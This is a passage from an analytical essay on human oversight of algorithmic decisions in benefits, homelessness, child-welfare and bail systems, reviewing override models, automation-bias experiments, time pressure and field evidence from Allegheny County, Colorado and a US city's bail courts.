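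With two periods and one override, the threshold is the average gain she can expect in the final period. Suppose she measures gains in months of stable housing. Half the time the rule is already right and an override gains nothing, a quarter of the time it gains two months, and a quarter of the time it gains ten. The average is (½ × 0) + (¼ × 2) + (¼ × 10) = 3 months, so in the first period she should use the override for a gain of ten but not for a gain of two. This plan gains 4.75 months on average, compared with 4.5 if she takes the first gain that appears.

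If the possible gains are five and seven months instead, the average is still three, but both now exceed the threshold and she should take whichever comes first. Waiting is worthwhile only when a much better opportunity might turn up. In a related result, Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution, not on the size of the gains. Multiplying every gain by ten also multiplies the threshold by ten, so she makes the same choices. She saves her overrides for rare cases when those bring enormous gains, and uses them earlier and more routinely when the gains are more alike.

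If a reviewer has at least as many overrides as periods, the threshold for using one falls to zero, and she can override whenever doing so would improve the outcome. With fewer, she may knowingly leave a worse outcome in place, however able and conscientious she is. A low override rate could therefore mean that reviewers are saving their overrides for serious cases. Giving reviewers more overrides lowers the threshold, unless the agency adds periods at the same rate, as Lipsky would expect.

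The model fits the allocation of scarce places better than the correction of mistakes. A housing place that goes to one household is unavailable to another, but paying Dana what she is owed doesn't normally reduce the next claimant's benefit. Her caseworker rations time instead. The caseworker in the model sees the gain first, while Dana's has to spend much of that time before she knows whether there is anything to correct. Even if the claim is sound, the time she spent checking it is lost to the next claimant. Time pressure is therefore likely to make her look for errors less often, and she will never know about many of the ones she leaves. Her situation is closer to that of Lipsky's caseworker, who doesn't have time to calculate whether to look.

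### Evidence from St Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there used professional judgement, without software recommendations, to place households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The researchers estimated the usual rule by fitting a decision tree, a short series of questions about each household, to the caseworkers' placements. They counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. These overrides are departures from the caseworkers' own common practice, so they can't show how people respond to a machine's advice.

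The researchers then asked whether overrides changed after people left either kind of accommodation and freed places. The table shows the change in odds associated with a typical (one standard deviation) increase in departures over the previous week.

| Departures in the previous week | Odds of choosing transitional housing when the tree predicted shelter | Odds of choosing shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing |
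|---|---|---|
| 4.4 more from transitional housing | 10% higher (weak evidence) | 19% lower |
| 5.7 more from emergency shelter | 16% lower | 16% higher |

Caseworkers were more willing to depart from the usual rule to place people in whichever accommodation had openings. But overrides in the other direction fell, so the overall share of placements that differed from the decision tree's prediction barely changed.

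This result fits both the model, in which more capacity makes an override easier, and the much simpler idea that people respond to shortages. Pokharel and colleagues accept that they can't use it to distinguish between the two, and call it a consistency check. They also didn't observe the gain from each override, so the data don't show whether the caseworkers' exceptions helped anyone.

The odds of an override also varied over the week and the fiscal year. They were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 per cent lower at weekends. Compared with October, when the US federal fiscal year begins, they were 30 per cent lower in November, 41 per cent lower in December and 29 per cent lower in June. The model predicts that scarce resources will be used early in this way when gains are fairly similar.

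Pokharel and colleagues warn that the timing results are only descriptive. A busier Monday can't by itself raise the share of placements that are overrides, because the extra cases also raise the total. But staff may leave difficult weekend cases until Monday, and those cases may need more exceptions. Budgets and reporting cycles also restart in October. The November drop is hard to explain as a yearly allowance running out, because only a month of the fiscal year had passed. These figures therefore don't establish that an agency's reviewers run short of discretion by Friday.

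### Who answers for the signature

Scarcity and software can both reduce a caseworker's control over a decision while leaving her name on it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest the machine to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person may be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

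Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. They thought the system held too much water because they relied on a misleading gauge and had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters. Yet the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. Newspapers used the term to refer to the operators, not the people who designed the control room.

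Elish describes how the crew of Air France Flight 447 had to take control in an emergency in 2009, after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and Elish cites research showing that skills decay when automation takes over. A caseworker who approves sound recommendations all year may be similarly out of practice when a difficult claim arrives.

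People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The public blamed the software. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who reported pain, and that investigators had studied the cause for months before the public heard of it. Wrongly refused benefits also tend to come to light slowly, so newspapers may blame caseworkers less than they blamed the operators at Three Mile Island. Inside the agency, though, managers can still blame the caseworker who signed the decision.

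Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Green argues that in government, rules requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies shift accountability for harmful software onto the staff who operate it.

A possible objection is that a signature ought to carry responsibility. If caseworkers could blame the software, they would have less reason to check it, and claimants would have nobody to hold to account. Elish accepts part of this, writing that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't answer to society in the same way. American aviation rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. The Dutch grants office also offers some support. Before computers took over, senior officials there had to sign their officers' decisions, and Bovens and Zouridis describe the signature as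 a check on the officers' power.

But a senior official who signed a grant could also question or refuse it. The aviation rule likewise makes the pilot the "final authority" over the aircraft, although Elish argues that automation can leave a pilot with formal authority but much less control of the aircraft. The reply is persuasive only where the person who signs has real control.

If Dana's caseworker had ample time, could see the doctor's letter and had the power to approve the claim, the caseworker should answer for signing a denial without reading it. If the caseworker's manager allowed two minutes per claim, much of the responsibility is the manager's, and some belongs to whoever set the staffing budget. If the denial came from a coding mistake that the caseworker's screen didn't reveal, the vendor and the officials who accepted the software should answer for it.

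When responsibility is divided in this way, each person who contributed to a failure can point to the others, and Dana may find that nobody answers for the denial. A signature at least gives an investigator somewhere to start. An agency could keep the caseworker's signature on the decision and also require the manager who sets the daily quota and the official who approves the software to sign for those choices.

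## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Whether Dana's caseworker could have caught the software's mistake depends partly on how people respond to automated advice. Experimenters can study this because they choose the cases, know the right answers and decide who sees which advice. They can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often people accept it.

A reviewer who agrees with wrong advice might have got the case wrong without it, so some experimenters compare people who see advice with people who don't. Others ask each person for an answer, show her the advice and let her change her answer. They can then measure how often good advice corrected a mistake and how often bad advice caused one.

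### Experts and crowdworkers

Green concluded in 2022 that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms in the ways policies expect. But the results depend a good deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who judged matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the studies in which experts did a task from their own work, three found much weaker automation bias and four found none. These counts are approximate because the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.

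The survey attributes much of the difference between experts and crowdworkers to incentives, because crowdworkers try to finish as many tasks as they can. But experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of incentives. A caseworker with two minutes per claim has expert knowledge but also has reason to hurry, as crowdworkers do.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The key threshold was 25 per cent. Across 560 assessments, the experts crossed that threshold to follow the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Automation bias therefore affected only about 7 per cent of all assessments, but it accounted for more than half of the changes that crossed the threshold.

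The paper divides 38 by 560 and reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong from the start, and automation bias in this sense could not occur in either. The rate must have been higher among the remaining assessments. An agency that divided its missed errors by all its claims would also get a misleadingly low figure.

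### Following advice when it suits

A reviewer may also accept advice selectively, depending on what she already believes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies of this tendency, including one by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who call it "selective adherence".

In the first of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and again found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance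 when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between human and algorithmic predictions.

These results suggest that replacing the software with a human adviser would not remove the problem. They don't show how experienced officials behave. But according to the title of another study cited by Gaudeul and colleagues (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations "if they confirm their professional judgment". If Dana's caseworker already suspects that people who quit are avoiding work, a recommendation to deny the claim may stop her looking further.

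Gaudeul and colleagues ran an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in 2023. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people whom the researchers had earlier asked to add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well in these tests.

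Of the participants, 460 decided alone, and 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally, despite the warning. Those who decided alone favoured women over otherwise similar men, although 51 per cent of all participants said they preferred male applicants. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair model and became a disadvantage with the generic model, where choices also shifted against Italians.

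EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim. The second is harder to judge because participants often went against the models' grades. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The generic model alone would always have chosen the applicant with the higher grade, so the professionals probably reduced its discrimination while passing some of it on.

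The professionals also discounted useful advice from the model. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model, and those who received AI advice earned no more than those who didn't. They often overrode the advice, and were often wrong to do so. A frontline agency therefore can't assume that its reviewers are finding mistakes just because they often disagree with the software.

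In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. A caseworker may be similarly unwilling to challenge a recommendation that her agency has told her to use.

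### Advice from language models

Language models can help caseworkers advise people on benefits. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with caseworkers from nonprofit organisations, who guide people through the rules of programmes such as food assistance but don't decide their claims. The caseworkers answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly without chatbot suggestions. Suggestions from the best chatbots raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76 per cent.

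This is a large gain, and an agency that refused such help because reviewers might rely on it too much would leave many mistakes uncorrected. But average performance can improve while people get worse at spotting the chatbot's errors, as seems to have happened in an experiment with doctors.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model's answer. Over 736 pairs of responses, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each one supported its answer. When they judged that at least one did, the rate at which they adopted correct recommendations rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but the rate at which they resisted incorrect ones fell from 92 to 35 per cent.

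The researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that its source supported it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the figures are a reason to be careful with well-documented drafts. A draft denying Dana's claim could accurately quote the rule on leaving a job and still be wrong because it left out the doctor's letter. Checking the quotation would not reveal the omission and would make the draft look sounder.

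### What happens when time is short

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested the effect of a deadline directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). They paid American crowdworkers to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one about 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise.

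In the main experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. About half of them saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which turned red when they went over. Some participants had no AI advice, some saw it with the puzzle, and some had to give their own answer before seeing it. A fourth group got a random mix of the three. The accuracy score gives one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one. "Flawed advice followed" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants accepted.

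| Arrangement | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | No | 86 | 0.66 | n/a |
| No AI advice | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | n/a |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, then advice | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

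When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer raised acceptance of flawed advice by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. The accuracy score fell by only 0.03 because hurried people also accepted good advice, which saved time. A manager who looked only at speed and average accuracy would probably have judged the timer a success.

Suppose software recommends an outcome on all 10,000 claims in the invented agency and gets 600 wrong. If caseworkers missed errors at the same rates as participants in these puzzles and never overrode a correct recommendation, 246 errors would get through without the timer and 354 with it. The timer would lead to 108 more people getting a wrong decision, although the agency's overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point, from 97.5 to 96.5 per cent.

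Swaroop and colleagues had earlier switched the timer on and off for the same 159 people in five-minute blocks. They found that the timer did not significantly increase reliance on flawed advice when the advice appeared with the puzzle. People who had worked with the timer kept up much the same pace after it was removed, which made the two conditions hard to tell apart. If caseworkers do the same, an agency's staff may keep reviewing at the speed they learned during a surge in claims, even after the agency relaxes its targets. This extrapolates from a few minutes of puzzles, but an agency could test it cheaply by comparing review times before and after a change in targets.

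Experts respond to time pressure too, though the evidence is weaker. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measures reliance on AI in the tumour-cell task on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7 per cent under pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Both papers cover 560 assessments of the same task, so they probably describe a single experiment and should count as one piece of evidence. Both base these comparisons on descriptive averages.

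*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people less likely to use AI advice appropriately and slightly reduced their accuracy. Which part of a review an agency shortens may also matter. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and co-authors, who cut the time people had either to form their own answer or to reconsider it after seeing the advice. Cutting the time to form an answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it. So a deadline can also lead a reviewer to keep her own first answer when the software is right.

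All of these experiments vary the time available for a task. None randomly assigns more staff to some public offices or fewer claims to some caseworkers. They therefore support the view that extra time helps people resist bad advice, but not any particular estimate of how many mistakes an additional caseworker would prevent. Managers could use the additional caseworker to process more claims, as Lipsky expected, without giving each claim more time.

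### Remedies and the time they take

The evidence here best supports asking reviewers for an independent judgement before showing them the software's output. With the timer on, people who had to answer first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the advice at once, and accepted 44 per cent of flawed recommendations instead of 59 per cent. Without the timer, people who saw the advice at once took 35 seconds longer per puzzle than they did with it, and accepted 41 per cent. In this experiment, answering first achieved most of the reduction that removing the timer did, with less than half the extra time.

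The 14 seconds amount to about a third more time per decision. If that proportion held in a benefits office, a two-minute review would take about 41 seconds longer. For 10,000 claims a year, that adds about 114 hours, or roughly $7,200 at the Roosevelt Institute's figure of $63 an hour. A fifteen-minute review would take five minutes longer and cost about $54,000 more, although a reviewer with that much time may already be forming her own view and need less of the extra time. Without the timer, the people who answered first took only three seconds longer, which is well within the margin of error.

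Answering before seeing the machine's advice helps some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who often accepted flawed advice and those who seldom did. In the group with mixed arrangements and a timer, answering first raised the more reliant participants' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. The others did about as well when they saw the advice at once, and were usually faster. Participants' reliance in the first half of the session predicted their reliance in the second half. An agency could in principle require an independent judgement only on difficult claims and only from reviewers who tend to miss errors, but it would first need to measure how often each reviewer misses them.

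Swaroop and colleagues suggest, based on research with experts, that people who have already worked out an answer may ignore good advice, although accuracy did not suffer in their own experiment. In practice, Dana's caseworker can judge the claim independently only if the screen hides the recommendation until she has recorded her view. Hiding the output is not enough for fraud flags, because a reviewer who receives only flagged claims knows that the software flagged every one. The agency would have to mix in some unflagged claims, which would take extra time but would also show how many errors the model had missed.

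Warnings and explanations take less time, but the evidence that they work is poor. Gaudeul and colleagues showed participants how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade and told them when the model might discriminate, yet participants followed the potentially discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked.

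Penalising reviewers for mistakes can make them less accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money spent 40 per cent longer on their initial decisions and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but they used the advice less appropriately and were less accurate overall. So a log showing that a caseworker spent longer on a file doesn't prove that she reviewed it better.

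Another proposal would require reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software. Many forms require a reason only when someone departs from a recommendation, which makes agreeing quicker. Neither Swaroop and colleagues nor Gaudeul and colleagues tested this remedy, so the argument for it rests on incentives. If each explanation took one minute, explaining 10,000 agreements a year would take 167 hours and cost about $10,500. The benefit would depend on what the agency asked for. If it asked only for a reason, a caseworker could paste "meets criteria" into every file. To answer a specific question such as "What evidence supports the claimant's reason for leaving?", she would at least have to consult the doctor's letter.

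Seeded errors are wrong recommendations that the agency deliberately puts in the queue, with the right answers recorded elsewhere. They would directly measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, which an override rate can't do. Suppose the agency gives each caseworker 50 seeded claims a year. At fifteen minutes each, reviewing them would take 12.5 hours and cost about $790 per caseworker, not counting the time experts spend writing them. If a caseworker catches 30 of the 50, the agency can estimate her detection rate at 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a serious problem but not to rank most caseworkers against each other.

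The experiments on time pressure use planted errors to measure reviewers' behaviour, but they don't test whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful afterwards. It might, or reviewers might learn to recognise the artificial claims and check real ones less carefully. An agency that planted errors would also have to remove every artificial claim before it led to a payment or a denial.

### From twenty minutes to a working year

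Random assignment is the main strength of this research. Swaroop and colleagues can attribute the increased reliance on flawed advice to the timer because they chose at random who saw one. In an ordinary benefits office, managers might give the least experienced caseworkers the simplest claims, or hire reviewers after a scandal, and either would make it hard to measure the effect of extra time.

But these experiments isolate the effect of time by removing most of what surrounds a caseworker's decision. Swaroop and colleagues put all the information on the screen, so nobody had to find a missing document or call a doctor. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, participants have seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft before an automated adviser makes a recommendation. Such tasks can show whether people accept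 advice that contradicts what they see. Dana's caseworker may never see the contradiction, because the letter is in a file she hasn't opened.

The experiments also make errors far more common than they are likely to be at work. About 40 per cent of the recommendations in the alien puzzles were wrong or inferior, compared with 6 per cent in the invented agency. A caseworker who approves 16 sound recommendations for each bad one has less reason to keep checking than someone who finds a mistake every few minutes, and her vigilance may decline over months, which a 20-minute session can't detect. Her use of the tools may also change. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

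Career concerns also affect how caseworkers review decisions. The best-performing crowdworkers in each group could win a $3 bonus, whereas a caseworker who overrides the software may have to justify the decision to a manager, miss her daily target or take the blame for an overpayment. If she wrongly denies Dana's claim, Dana cannot pay her rent, but the caseworker may never hear about it.

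## What agency records show about overrides and outcomes

An agency's records cover months or years of real cases, which a 20-minute experiment can't. But they are harder to interpret, because nobody has recorded the right answer to each case. The simplest figure is the override rate, the share of software outputs that reviewers reject or change. How to interpret that rate depends on how often the software is wrong.

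### What an override rate can prove

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and caseworkers override six. Six overrides can correct at most six errors, so at least 94 people receive a wrong decision signed by a caseworker. The override rate is informative here because it puts an upper limit of 6 per cent on the share of errors corrected.

If caseworkers change 60 recommendations instead, the override rate of 6 per cent proves much less. They may have corrected 60 errors, which leaves 40. Or they may have overturned 60 correct recommendations, so that 160 people get a wrong decision and the agency would have done better without reviewers. The result could also be anywhere in between.

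Even the low override rate indicates poor review only because the example states the number of errors. If the software had made only six errors, the same six overrides might have caught them all. An agency therefore needs a separate estimate of the error rate, for instance from a sample audit, before it can interpret its overrides.

The override rate should also be reported separately for each type of recommendation, because a single average can hide large differences. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges in one American city overrode 12 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that caseworkers in Allegheny County's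 child-protection service declined to investigate 34 per cent of the cases that software had flagged for mandatory investigation.

An override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to errors. Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers in St Louis departed from their usual placements more readily when the alternative accommodation had openings.

Both the judges and the Allegheny caseworkers sometimes overrode the software. To find out whether those overrides helped, researchers had to link each decision to what happened afterwards or to what the software should have recommended.

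### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, more than the county can investigate, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). In August 2016, the county began showing caseworkers a score from 1 to 20 for each call. The software scores each child's risk of being placed outside the home and risk of being reported again, and displays the highest score. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the software flags the case for mandatory investigation. A caseworker can still close the case without investigating if a supervisor approves.

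After the launch, the county discovered that queries to its live database were wrongly returning zeros for some of the software's inputs. This made some families' scores wrong, though usually not by much. The fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study caseworkers who had been shown false scores, which would be unethical to do as an experiment. They worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the one shown. They excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families with open investigations, leaving 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017.

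Caseworkers investigated 66 per cent of cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the software had flagged by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the caseworkers had found families with real problems.

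Caseworkers could do this because the fault affected the calculation but not the underlying records, which they could still open and had learned to interpret before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well, since they would never have screened calls without a score.

In this research, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the software should have produced, and even a correctly calculated score is only a forecast. A caseworker who ignored the score and relied on the call would also appear to correct the software's mistakes. Caseworkers investigated 71 per cent of cases in the mandatory range after the launch, up from 58 per cent before it, so they did pay the score some attention. But much of their success may have come from assessing each call as they always had, rather than from noticing that a score looked odd. If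 so, the safeguard was the full human assessment, and an agency that shortened that assessment because it now had a score would lose the protection.

The mistaken flags probably still had some effect. Caseworkers investigated 57 per cent of the mistakenly flagged cases, compared with about 45 per cent of all the calls on which they had discretion. Part of the difference may arise because the software was more likely to flag a case by mistake if its correct score was close to the threshold. Even so, some families may have been investigated because of a database fault.

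The overall investigation rate was about 45 per cent both before and after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. When a caseworker overrides the software to investigate one family, she probably uses capacity that would otherwise have gone to another.

### Racial disparities and a corrected dataset

In 2022, Cheng and co-authors used Allegheny County's records to study whether caseworkers reduced or increased the software's racial disparities. The county then told them that the data contained errors in children's ID numbers and sent a corrected file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis on the corrected data. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases the county investigated,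 and the shares it would have investigated if it had followed the software alone.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the software | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Caseworkers with the software | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that caseworkers reduced the disparity that the software would have produced on its own. The figures support this, but caseworkers may only have kept the software from adding to the existing disparity, which was almost the same after the software was introduced as before.

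The software, acting alone, would also have investigated more of these children than caseworkers did, about 59 per cent compared with about 47 per cent. A county with only enough investigators for the lower rate couldn't reach the higher one. A stricter rule of investigating only the mandatory cases would have covered 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. At the caseworkers' investigation rate, the software's gap would therefore probably fall between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still wider than the caseworkers' gap.

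The correction reversed the results on accuracy. In the original data, the software alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and caseworkers using it for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, caseworkers were slightly ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also warn that the measure is unreliable, because a decision to investigate can affect whether the authorities later remove the child, which is one of the outcomes the software predicts. Caseworkers also don't agree that these are the right outcomes to judge them by.

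An analyst who relied on the first file would have reported that caseworkers made the software's decisions less accurate. An apparent rise of about 10 percentage points in the investigation rate also disappeared in the second file. Outside researchers learned of the problem only because county employees noticed it and shared better data.

### A field experiment in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar tool made children safer. Their experiment ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children from 2,832 reports.

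Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five caseworkers met to review new reports. For each report, the team read the allegation aloud and looked up the family's history. If the researchers had randomly assigned the household to the treatment group, the team could then open a score from 1 to 20. In the control group, the screen showed no score.

The score predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14 per cent chance and a score of 20 to a 48 per cent chance. The software used the family's past contact with social services but no information about the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available. The software made no explicit recommendation, so this county had no official override rate.

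Grimon and Mills tracked the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had about 13 injury-related admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 in the control group, a reduction of 21 per cent. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.068). An index combining six hospital measures linked to maltreatment also fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, which just met the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.046).

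The teams achieved this without doing more investigations. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score, but seem to have chosen better when they had it. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 per cent when it didn't.

Teams with the score didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children than teams without it. The closest thing to an override in this experiment is a decision not to investigate a child who scored 20. These children went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams lacked the tool, compared with about 0.1 when teams had it. The evidence is again weak (p = 0.070), but it suggests that teams with the tool went against high scores about as often as the others but chose better when to do so. An agency that counted only how often teams made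 these decisions would have seen no improvement.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved caseworkers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. The teams' notes modestly support this, because teams with the score more often mentioned custody, siblings and the timing of events.

Almost all of the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, as the longest quarter did. A 15-minute discussion among five people takes 75 minutes of staff time. Teams with the score didn't finish significantly sooner, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same results from one caseworker with two minutes.

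The experiment is good evidence that advice from software helped experienced teams, but weaker evidence of the value of their review. Measuring that value would require a third group in which the software decided alone. The law ruled this out because some allegations require an investigation whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead simulated this group, using assumptions that favoured the software. Teams given the score had better outcomes than the simulated group, but the difference was within the margin of error.

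The results on race are similarly uncertain because only 170 children in the experiment were Black. When teams could see the score, they investigated far fewer Black children with below-average risk, and the large gap between them and other low-scoring children closed.

### Bail judges compared with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about overrides. They study the mid-Atlantic US city where judges overrode 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Judges there may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They see two risk scores, a recommendation and the facts behind it. They also see information the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

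A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one even if she judges people equally well, because she releases riskier defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

**effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate**

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20 per cent. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, 14 would have missed court or been arrested again, a rate of 17.5 per cent. The judge's discretion therefore raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. The algorithm would have released the same number of people, so her leniency can't explain the difference, and she must have chosen less well whom to release.

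The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. In this city, cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release some defendants who resemble those strict judges detain. The researchers use the lenient judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes. Without these estimates, they could only assume the best or the worst about everyone in detention, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. An agency that gives its hardest cases to its best reviewers can't use this method, and may be unable to tell from its records whether those reviewers help.

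On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random.

The successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, although far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. A manager could not have identified the successful judges by their override rates or seniority.

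Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the unsuccessful ones attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The unsuccessful judges also became less willing to release unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A graph that NBER published shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points. The successful judges did not react this way.

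Judges may also follow or reject advice because of how it would look. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges facing competitive elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and then returned to normal. Their override rate fell during that time, but misconduct hardly changed, so their decisions were not noticeably better.

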